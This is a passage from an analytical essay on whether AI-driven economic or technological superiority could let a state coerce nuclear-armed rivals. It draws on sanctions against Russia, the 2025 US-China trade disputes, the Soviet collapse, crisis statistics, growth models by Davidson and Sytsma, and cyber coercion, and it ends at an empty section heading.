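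When Vladimir Putin raised the readiness of his nuclear forces three days after invading Ukraine, he cited both the sanctions and hostile statements by NATO leaders. Western governments kept adding sanctions anyway, and no nuclear response followed. His arsenal was much more useful in keeping NATO armies out of the war. Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine because, he said, that would mean a third world war.

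The Russian economy shrank by a little over 1 per cent in 2022. Military spending then drove growth of about 4 per cent in each of the next two years. Sanctions still hurt Russia, which lost most of its European gas market, paid more for smuggled components, and had a central bank interest rate of 21 per cent by late 2024. In October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and in December the EU agreed to keep the Russian central bank's reserves frozen indefinitely. Growth had slowed to about 1 per cent by then, but Russia was still fighting and demanding more Ukrainian land.

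Western governments limited their own pressure on Russia by designing the price cap to keep its oil flowing, because losing that supply would have raised fuel prices for their own voters. China and India bought the oil that Europe stopped buying, and Chinese firms supplied much of the machinery and electronics Russia needed. A state with superintelligent AI might have fewer such problems if its own economy could withstand the disruption and other countries depended on it too much to help the target. But that would require a stronger position in the world economy than the whole Western coalition had in 2022.

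### Chips against rare earths

In 2025 the United States and China each tried to exploit the other's dependence. In April Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent to shrink the trade deficit and get China to act against the ingredients of fentanyl. China retaliated with tariffs and began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. Within weeks carmakers outside China were running short of magnets, and Ford had to close a Chicago plant temporarily.

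The United States responded in May by restricting sales of chip-design software, aircraft engine parts and ethane. By July it had lifted those restrictions in exchange for Chinese promises to license rare-earth exports. It had also agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, an AI chip whose sale it had blocked in April.

The truce did not last long. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. On 9 October China announced far wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new truce in South Korea on 30 October.

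| What the United States conceded | What China conceded |
|---|---|
| A one-year suspension of the new rule on subsidiaries | A one-year suspension of the controls announced on 9 October |
| A cut in the fentanyl-related tariff from 20 to 10 per cent | A promise to restrict exports of fentanyl ingredients |
| A one-year suspension of port fees on Chinese ships | A suspension of its own port fees, and new purchases of American soybeans |

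China kept the licensing system from April, and the United States kept its ban on the most advanced chips. But in December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20.

Nuclear weapons played no visible part in any of this. China could resist because it controlled materials that American factories could not quickly replace. The United States was in its strongest position in the technology that matters most for AI, but it still had to make concessions over magnets. Superintelligence might find a way to do without rare earths, but the leading state would remain exposed to this kind of retaliation until new mines, refineries or motor factories were running. How long that would take depends on how fast an AI-driven economy could grow.

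### Attacks on a nuclear-armed state

Armed force is riskier than sanctions, but nuclear-armed states have sometimes accepted military defeat. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional force can coerce such a state under two conditions. The challenger must be able to win while limiting where it fights, what it attacks, how many forces it uses and how long the operation takes. It also needs a strong second-strike capability, so that the target cannot hope to escape defeat by escalating.

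India's conduct in the 1999 Kargil War fits this description fairly well. A year after both countries had openly tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops secretly occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control in Kashmir. India, whose economy was about seven times the size of Pakistan's, demanded that they leave. It retook many of the positions by force but kept its soldiers and aircraft on its own side of the line. Pakistan withdrew its remaining troops, partly because of American pressure. India got what it demanded, but this only involved a few mountain ridges and restored the situation before the crisis.

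*Threading the Needle* argues that such successes should be rare, because the limits that keep a war small also make it harder to win. Much better AI could ease this problem. A military that could win within days, without attacking the target's missile bases or approaching its capital, would have many more ways to win while keeping the war small.

Ukraine has gone much further than India did. It has no nuclear weapons, and it wants Russia to end the invasion. In August 2024 its army crossed into Russia's Kursk region and seized roughly 1,000 square kilometres, parts of which it held for more than six months. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian agents launched 117 drones from trucks deep inside Russia. The drones hit long-range bombers at several air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about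 20 were hit, of which 10 were destroyed.

Some of these bombers belonged to Russia's nuclear forces. Since 2020, Russian doctrine had listed attacks on military sites needed for a nuclear response as possible grounds for nuclear use, and Putin had broadened the conditions in November 2024. Russia responded to the June attack with conventional missiles and drones. So a nuclear-armed state can suffer an invasion of its territory and damage to its nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, and its real threshold for nuclear use can be much higher than its published one.

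A leading state should still be cautious about relying on this. Russia could be patient because Ukraine had no prospect of marching on Moscow, and the bomber attack left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched. The same strike by the United States might have looked like the start of an attack meant to destroy Russia's nuclear forces. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces in southern Ukraine risked being cut off, American officials put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at around 50 per cent. The raid and the incursion also failed to make Russia stop the war.

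### The Soviet collapse

The best historical evidence for the bypass argument is the end of the Soviet Union. Between 1989 and 1991, it lost its allies in Eastern Europe, accepted a united Germany in NATO, and broke up into fifteen countries. These are the largest losses any nuclear-armed state has suffered, and the Soviet arsenal of around 30,000 warheads did not prevent them.

The United States pressed the Soviet Union for forty years. It wanted Soviet forces out of Eastern Europe and Afghanistan, deep cuts in nuclear arms, and better treatment of dissidents. The American economy was at least twice the size of the Soviet one. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology and armed the Afghan resistance, and under Ronald Reagan the United States sharply increased its military spending. The CIA estimated that the Soviet military absorbed around 15 per cent or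 more of national output in the 1980s, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States.

In *Reagan and the Russians* (1994), Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein disputed the popular story that Reagan's build-up bankrupted the Soviet Union. They argued that Soviet military spending had not surged in response. The spending was a heavy burden, but it had been one since well before Reagan took office.

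Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms after the collapse, made a better case in *The Soviet Collapse* (2007) that outside economic pressure constrained Moscow. The Soviet Union paid for imported grain largely by selling oil. After Saudi Arabia increased production in late 1985, the price of oil fell by about half, and Moscow started borrowing heavily from Western banks and governments. In Gaidar's account, the leadership could not crack down violently in Eastern Europe or the Baltic republics without losing loans it desperately needed. If he is right, dependence on foreign money helped stop a nuclear superpower from using force to defend its own territory.

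This closely matches what the bypass argument predicts, but Washington had not planned it. Saudi Arabia had its own reason to pump more oil, since it had been losing market share for years by holding production down, although some writers credit the Reagan administration with persuading it. The Soviet Union had also made itself vulnerable by running its farms so badly that it had to import bread grain despite having some of the world's best soil.

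Germany is the clearest case of the West getting a specific concession. Mikhail Gorbachev had strongly opposed a united Germany in NATO. In 1990 he accepted it and agreed to withdraw more than 300,000 Soviet troops, while West Germany promised about 12 billion marks for the withdrawal and a further 3 billion in interest-free credit. The money mattered, but he had already decided not to hold Eastern Europe by force. In terms of the earlier model, he had come to value the stake less before the West offered to pay for it.

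Internal causes explain the final breakup better. The planned economy had been stagnating since the 1970s. Gorbachev's reforms weakened the Communist Party, the only institution holding the country together, before anything could replace it. They also allowed elections in which nationalists won power in the republics, including Boris Yeltsin in Russia itself. Vladislav Zubok's history *Collapse* (2021) attributes much of the collapse to Gorbachev's decisions. Hardliners who attempted a coup in August 1991 cut Gorbachev off from his nuclear briefcase, but that did not help them against a crowd in Moscow that the army would not fire on. In December, more than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence.

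The United States had not asked for this last outcome. George H. W. Bush visited Kyiv in August 1991 and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", partly because he worried about what would happen to the nuclear weapons.

North Korea and Cuba suffered worse economic shocks in the 1990s than the Soviet Union had in the 1980s, and North Korea had a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Both regimes survived. Their rulers were willing to keep power by force and did not open up their political systems. This suggests that outside pressure narrowed Soviet choices and made the crisis worse, but probably would not have broken up the country without Gorbachev's reforms.

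The Soviet collapse therefore shows that a state can lose its vital interests with its nuclear arsenal intact, which is the most surprising part of the bypass argument. Soviet leaders had no foreign army to deter and no single act to retaliate against. It is less clear whether an outside power could cause such a collapse on purpose. It would have to influence the beliefs and ambitions of its rival's elite, which economic pressure did only indirectly in the Soviet case.

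### Counting threats and crises

Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened military force to make another change the status quo. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied before the challenger had to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and others 32 per cent, according to Perkovich's review of their 2017 book. Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over their target did even worse, at 16 per cent.

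Nuclear-armed states succeeded only ten times, and three of those successes were the same event, the withdrawal of Serbian heavy weapons from around Sarajevo, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. Sechser and Fuhrmann also examined 348 territorial disputes from 1919 to 1995, in which nuclear-armed states won concessions 35 per cent of the time and other states 36 per cent. They explain the poor record partly by the stakes. A coercer is usually trying to gain something the target wants to keep, and people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

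Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) reached a different conclusion by considering only crises with nuclear-armed states on both sides, a set of 52 observations from 20 crises. States with more warheads than their opponent were more likely to achieve their goals. He argues that the side with more warheads expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore accept more risk. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he called the finding "strong and unambiguous" and said it survived a wide range of statistical checks. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) rejects the historical case for superiority as selective and often contradicted by primary sources.

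Lauren Sukin and Abby Fanlo found that Kroenig's result depends on what counts as superiority. They tested every possible threshold on crisis data up to 2010, as Sukin explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023). A state with at least one more warhead than its opponent appeared to have an advantage, but the advantage disappeared when they looked only at crises in which one side had at least twice as many warheads. When the ratio was at least eighteen to one, the weaker side deterred the stronger 82 per cent of the time, and at fifty to one the stronger side always failed.

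Very few crises have been so unequal, so this pattern could be due to chance and may not mean that a state hoping to dominate its rivals would struggle. If there had been only five crises at the highest ratio, for example, a stronger side with a true 45 per cent chance of winning each one would still lose all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Downes and Glaser object that most of the crises in these datasets involved no nuclear threat. They found ten demands since 1945 that were backed by an explicit or tacit threat to use nuclear weapons, of which three succeeded. These were the Soviet threat to China, the American threat to Japan in 1945, and the American threat to the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which both superpowers got part of what they wanted. Of the three targets, only China and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons.

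### How often sanctions succeed

Studies of sanctions have much larger samples and disagree just as strongly. The standard reference, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, classed about 34 per cent of the cases since 1914 as at least partly successful. The rate was 51 per cent when the goal was a modest change of policy, but 21 per cent when it was to stop a military adventure, as it was in the West's sanctions on Russia over Ukraine.

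In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape checked an earlier edition of the study, which had classed 40 of 115 cases as successes. He accepted five of the 40. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and that in eight the target had never made the concession. His standard is strict because it gives sanctions no credit when they worked alongside force. A state with superior AI would presumably combine the two, so Pape's figure probably understates what economic pressure could contribute.

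Daniel Drezner pointed out a different bias in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). A target that expects sanctions to hurt badly may give in to the threat alone. The sanctions that governments impose are therefore disproportionately ones the target thought it could bear, which makes economic coercion look weaker than it is.

### Advantages outside the sample

The same bias affects studies of nuclear crises, which matters a great deal for the bypass argument. Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, explains that a vastly weaker state will normally give in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. The unequal crises on record are therefore those in which the weaker side cared enough to resist. If salami tactics worked perfectly, the target would concede each small demand without a crisis, so the data would not include these successes.

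Success rates also don't measure how much a state asked for. In a hypothetical example on Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90 per cent of a disputed prize, weak states demand 30 per cent, and half of the demands in each group are accepted. Both groups have the same success rate, but the strong states get 45 per cent of the prize on average and the weak ones get 15 per cent. Studying more cases would not fix this, because strength affects what states demand as well as whether they get it.

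Downes and Glaser argue that a known advantage rarely predicts who wins a crisis, because both sides took it into account before entering. An advantage the target discovers only after the confrontation has begun should help much more, as the atomic bomb did against Japan. A sudden AI breakthrough might have a similar effect, provided the target believed the breakthrough was real and no longer felt protected by its own retaliatory forces.

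The statistics also measure the wrong kind of superiority for predicting what superintelligence could do. Most compare numbers of warheads rather than the ability to retaliate. Economic ratios are already enormous, with the United States hundreds of times richer than North Korea, so a larger ratio alone might not change much. No stronger state has yet been able to replace every good its target could withhold, leave the target with no other trading partner, and reliably predict its decisions. A state with all of these abilities would be far outside the range of cases in the datasets, so past success rates could greatly understate its chances.

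## Could one country outgrow its rivals so far that their arsenals no longer protect them?

The United States has been hundreds of times richer than North Korea for decades and still cannot make it disarm. That gap has changed slowly, but a country whose economy was run by superintelligent AI might widen its lead faster every year, until it produced almost everything in the world. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he calls speculative. Forethought, a research group that studies how powerful AI could change the world, published it.

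He thinks a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this way without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it. His argument is therefore about how large an economic lead could become, not how much that lead would help against a nuclear-armed rival.

### How growth could widen a lead

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size doesn't change, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's would still be eight times as large a century later.

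Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern. A country today can use its output to build more factories, but raising another worker takes about two decades. If AI systems and robots could do every job, a country could build workers too. More output would buy more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy expanded. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

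He illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 20, its rival starts with 10, and k is 0.002. The leader initially grows at 4 per cent a year and the rival at 2 per cent.

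| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 10 | 33 | 12.5 | 73% |
| 20 | 100 | 16.7 | 86% |
| 24 | 500 | 19.2 | 96% |
| 24.75 | 2,000 | 19.8 | 99% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 25, so it must stop holding before then, as technology or raw materials reach their limits. Davidson's argument only requires the equation to hold long enough for the leader to far outgrow its rivals. The rival's share of total output has fallen from a third to 1 per cent, even though its own output has almost doubled.

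A country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's and growing at 3 per cent a year is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large. A modest lead could therefore grow into more than 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output, but only if growth becomes extremely fast by historical standards. Davidson finds it plausible that the best possible technology would allow output to double in weeks.

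### What the leader would have to do

The two countries in the example do not trade or learn from each other. With trade, the rest of the world could grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries together would start three times as large and outgrow it. A country or group of allies has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

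Davidson thinks AI might push a single country past that mark. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 72 per cent of the world total. If China's did so instead, China would produce two-thirds. The analogy is loose because Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it close to half of world output.

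An alliance seems able to outgrow its rivals more easily than a single country could. The United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output. But members of the alliance might worry about who would be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal countries can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold an alliance together.

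Even a very rich country would depend on others for essential goods. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He doesn't think this would necessarily stop the leader, because an economy that doubled every year would recover quickly. The leader could also reduce its dependence gradually rather than end trade suddenly.

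He takes the spread of technology much more seriously. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology invented elsewhere. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar models. Rivals can also pay to use an AI and train their own models on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

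The leading country's own companies would help spread its technology. AI is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American firm, for example, would profit greatly from showing German factories how to build better robots. Germany would then have robots that could build the next generation. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many highly profitable sales, which would make its own citizens poorer in the short run.

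Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a "concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also succeed, since it could use obedient AI to control the whole economy.

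Copying might be too slow to matter. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, the leader would make 50 years' worth of ordinary advances in six months. If human engineers needed a year to work out how a new robot was made, it would be long obsolete by the time they finished. But a follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy faster too. The outcome depends on whether the lead compounds faster than copying reduces it.

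### When an early lead becomes lasting dominance

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, models this contest between two blocs. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance by changing its policies. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

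Several feedbacks widen these gaps. Better AI is useful for more jobs, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and market saturation narrow them. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, the main equations are

rate of change of x = λₓx + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + λ_z z

where x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both in logarithms. The λ terms show how fast each gap closes by itself, or widens if λ is positive. β is the effect of wider use on quality, and ρ is the effect of quality on use. Even if both gaps would close on their own, the lead grows when

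βρ > λₓλ_z.

For example, suppose each gap would shrink by 20 per cent a year if left alone. Both λ terms are then −0.2, and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps eventually widen by about 10 per cent a year.

A positive λₓ means that better AI directly speeds up the development of better AI. The lead is then self-reinforcing for any values of β and ρ. A shortage of hardware doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres that the follower cannot afford.

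Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of three months to two years. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. That share ranged from 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the remaining runs, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

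These shares depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had self-reinforcing AI progress built in. Nearly four-fifths of those runs produced a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the others. The headline result therefore depends mainly on whether AI can speed up its own improvement without most of the gains leaking to the follower. Sytsma acknowledges that the ranges for β and ρ are guesses, because nothing comparable has happened before.

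The model also assumes that AI stays under its owners' control and can replace human workers perfectly, though lasting dominance can still occur in a version where the replacement is imperfect. The model leaves out alliances and military responses, and Sytsma stresses that the claim of a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance". How that advantage would translate into political power depends partly on deterrence.

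In the simulations, the follower has some reason to act early. In one test, it began restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader was five times richer. The strongest restrictions prevented 93 per cent of the hundredfold gaps that did not involve self-reinforcing AI, but only 12 per cent of those that did. Even with self-reinforcing AI, the gap took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold, and a nuclear-armed follower would still have its weapons during that time.

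### How large are AI leads now?

Today's leads in AI software last only months. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index of AI capabilities. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI also reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gain would take about seven months.

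Other measures give similar figures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60, well ahead of GLM-5.2's 51. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag for hacking, of six to seven months in October 2026.

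These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival is further behind than a comparison with released models suggests.

Comparisons of the United States and China disagree more. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. But Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed". By Stanford's measure, models from the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and the best American model was 2.7 per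 cent ahead in March 2026. The two findings are less contradictory than they sound, because a small difference in scores can still represent several months of work. Neither finding covers the stronger models released since.

Davidson's argument also requires more than software. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites Stanford figures in which the United States led in private investment and the number of notable models, while China led in research publications and robots. If growth came to depend on how fast a country could build machines that build more machines, China's industrial strength might outweigh a few months' lag in software.

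How much larger a seven-month lead makes an economy than its rival depends on how fast output doubles. If two equal economies followed the same growth path seven months apart, the leading one would be 2^(7/D) times as large as the other, where D is the doubling time in months.

| Time for output to double | How much larger the leader would be |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.4 per cent |
| 1 year | 50 per cent |
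| 1 month | 128 times |

Davidson estimates that machines, buildings and other physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, a seven-month lead would give the leader a valuable advantage but nothing close to world domination. He also considers a more extreme case, in which a single company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before its rivals catch up. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. He would bet against this immediately after AGI, but finds it more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first.

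Open-weight models also make it harder to keep a lead. A nuclear-armed state with enough chips can stay within a few months of the published frontier, even if the leader refuses to sell to it. That could change if developers stopped releasing their best models, but China, the most likely target of American pressure, develops many of the strongest open-weight models itself.

### Turning wealth into control

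Winter-Levy argued to Davidson that outgrowing the world would not by itself let a country dominate a rival that could still retaliate. Davidson agreed that omitting this point had been an oversight.

An economic lead therefore has to work through something the leader does with its wealth.

| What the leader does | Effect on the target | Would it reach vital interests? |
|---|---|---|
| Denies chips, AI services or markets | Makes it poorer and less advanced | Only if it can't feed, power or defend itself without them |
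| Buys influence | Wins over some of its officials, firms and trading partners | Possibly, if the regime splits or loses its last partner |
| Claims resources in space | Limits its future share of wealth | Not directly |
| Builds defences against nuclear attack | Weakens its threat to retaliate | Yes, if they work well enough |

### Denying chips, services and markets

In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used the term "weaponized interdependence" for the way some states exploit global networks. Money, data and components tend to pass through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch others (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). The SWIFT payment network has served both purposes. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected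 Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

A country that ran most of the world's AI in its own data centres would process requests from foreign banks, hospitals and factories, so its government could learn a great deal about how they worked. It could also threaten to cut them off. Foreign firms that had already replaced most of their staff with its AI could not easily go back to human workers.

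But this kind of leverage conflicts with the effort to outgrow everyone else. The leader has to sell a target something valuable to make it dependent, and every sale helps the target's engineers learn. If the leader withholds the technology to protect its lead, the target never comes to depend on it. Renting out AI while keeping the models at home would partly solve this problem, but a nuclear-armed rival would be among the customers most likely to see the danger of dependence and insist on having its own AI.

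A country cut off from chips or foreign markets falls further behind, but it can still govern itself and maintain its weapons. The sanctions on Russia and North Korea had roughly this effect. Cutting off food, fuel or medicine is much more dangerous. China, for example, imports most of its oil, so a leading state that could persuade or pay every supplier to stop selling could do enormous damage without a naval blockade.

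If a target's power grid or military supply system ran on the leader's AI, switching off that AI might cause as much harm as sabotage, and the target's government might respond as if it had been attacked. So the forms of denial that most threaten a country's vital interests are also the most likely to provoke a nuclear response.

### Buying influence

Wealth can also make conceding attractive. A country with an economy 100 times the size of the target's could double the target's national income by giving away 1 per cent of its own income. In the earlier model, this would lower v, the value the target places on holding out. No government has ever received such an offer, so there is little evidence about how many would refuse.

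The rulers of a nuclear-armed state would have a particular reason to refuse a payment that required them to give up their arsenal, because they would then depend on the leading country's goodwill. Muammar Gaddafi abandoned Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. Money cannot solve this problem unless the leading country can also guarantee the rulers' safety.

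Buying companies, ports and farmland inside the target would give the leader less power than it seems, because ownership depends on the target's courts and police. If the target's government seized the property, the leader could retaliate economically but could not safely send an army to get it back.

The target's trading partners might be easier to buy off. North Korea survived sanctions largely because China kept trading with it. A leading country rich enough to pay every neighbour to close its border could isolate a target far more completely than the United States ever managed. That would threaten the vital interests of a state that could not support itself. But the target would have plenty of warning, and it could threaten its neighbours as well as the leading country.

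### Claiming resources in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson suggests that a country could use a temporary lead to take control of the rest, along with the solar system's raw materials, and end up with more than 99.9 per cent of all available resources.

That would require a race in which the winner took nearly everything. If countries instead claimed resources in proportion to their economies, one with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of the resources and its lead would not grow. Davidson doesn't know which is more likely, but he thinks space could make an existing lead permanent. A country with 90 per cent of world output would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would then catch up unless it had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system.

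Expansion into space fits the bypass argument unusually well. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim territory there, but a rival government would find it hard to threaten nuclear war over a solar panel orbiting the Sun or a mine on an asteroid, because it would have lost nothing it currently owns. For the same reason, the expansion would not give the leader control of the rival's territory or government.

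The early stages would also be vulnerable. The target's missiles could reach satellites as well as launch sites and control centres on Earth. Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, disabled several satellites. A threat to do the same deliberately would be more believable than a threat to destroy a city, since the explosion itself need not kill anyone.

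### Could the target simply hold out?

A rival that can feed and power itself might accept exclusion from the new economy and rely on its arsenal, which would be no less dangerous to the leading country after that country grew richer. In the growth example, the rival's output almost doubled even as its share of the total fell to 1 per cent, so it could afford a larger arsenal at the end than at the start. North Korea has built dozens of warheads despite having one of the world's smallest economies per person.

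The main reply is that a large enough industrial lead would eventually threaten the arsenal itself. Sytsma calculates that if the leader produced a hundred times as much as the follower and spent 10 per cent of its output on AI hardware, it would spend as much in a year as the follower produced in ten. It could spend similar sums on missile defences, or on sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers.

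Adding a warhead has traditionally cost less than stopping one, but a country with a much larger economy than its rival could afford the difference. Suppose that stopping a warhead costs ten times as much as adding one, and that the rival spends 1 per cent of its output on new warheads. A country with an economy of the same size would have to spend 10 per cent of its output to stop them, while one with an economy 100 times as large would have to spend only 0.1 per cent.

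This calculation assumes that the defences work, which money alone may not ensure. In the earlier example of 300 warheads, a leading country that stopped almost 99 per cent of them could still lose several cities. The target could also try to get around the defences, for example by hiding a weapon on a ship.

Wealth might instead make the leader harder to destroy. It could build shelters for its population, spread out its industry and eventually move much of both into space. If most of its people and factories were beyond a rival's reach, nuclear retaliation would still be a catastrophe but would no longer end the country. Reaching that point would take much longer than gaining a large lead in output, since even very fast growth on Earth would not put millions of people in orbit within a few years.

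Even if the leader's economy far outgrows that of a self-sufficient target, the leader cannot safely take the target's territory or replace its government until it can rely on defences or dispersal to protect itself from the target's arsenal. It would have to put these protections in place while the target could still strike, and it could not hide an industrial project of that size, just as it could not hide a huge drone fleet around Taiwan.

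## Can cyberattack force a nuclear-armed state to give way?

Governments have hacked nuclear-armed rivals many times and gained very little by it. Hacking is still attractive to a leader hoping to get around a nuclear arsenal. Missile defences and drone fleets take years to build, and a rival can watch the work, whereas hacking needs no heavy industry and intruders may spend years inside a network before anyone notices them. Malware can also reach a power station that no army could safely approach.

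### Spying, sabotage and coercion

Most state hacking is espionage, which steals information and works best if the victim never finds out. Sabotage damages something the victim needs, which benefits the attacker even if the victim doesn't change its mind. Coercion is harder because the victim has to know what the attacker wants and believe that the harm will continue or get worse until it complies.

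The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet malware to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and it probably broke about a thousand of them. The attack came with no demand, and Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

Espionage can still help a state coerce a rival. A state that had read its target's cabinet papers would know which demands the target had already decided were not worth a fight. Salami tactics, in which a state makes a series of small demands, require this knowledge.

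### Why threats to hack are hard to use

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) applies four conditions from the older theory of coercion to hacking. The target must understand the threat and the demand, expect to be worse off resisting than complying, believe that the coercer will carry out the threat, and believe that the coercer will stop once the target complies.

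It is hard to make a threat of cyberattack both clear and credible. A government can display a missile without making it less useful, but if it describes the weakness it plans to exploit in a cyberattack, the victim will repair it. A vague threat avoids this problem but is easy to dismiss. War on the Rocks' *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* lists this difficulty among the reasons cyber operations coerce so poorly.

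The attacker may also lack a suitable cyberattack to threaten. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) explains that an attacker has to find a weakness, get in, reach the part of the network that controls something important, and deliver code that works there. The same bomb can destroy a hangar or a factory, but malware that stops one system may do nothing to another that runs a different version of the same software. The most important networks often have no internet connection, so getting in may require a human agent or equipment that someone has tampered with before delivery. When a crisis begins, a state may be able to reach only targets that don't matter much.

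Access to a target's systems is also temporary, because a routine software update can end it. An air force can keep a guided bomb for a decade, but General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that the command's tools "rarely last 6 months, let alone 6 years".

Even successful cyberattacks tend to do temporary damage. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove out to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. Wilde compares Russia's cyber campaign to air raids on civilian infrastructure, which have rarely made governments give in.

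Finally, an attacker that stays hidden cannot make a clear demand. A victim that doesn't know who hacked it doesn't know whom to obey, and an attacker that identifies itself risks retaliation. China may have tried something in between. In February 2024 American agencies announced that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of power, water and transport companies and stayed in some for at least five years. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had hinted in a private meeting that the intrusions were connected to American support for Taiwan. By hinting, an attacker can let the victim know who is threatening it, and over what, without admitting it publicly. American arms sales to Taiwan continued, though the access might matter more if a war began.

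### How often hacking has won concessions

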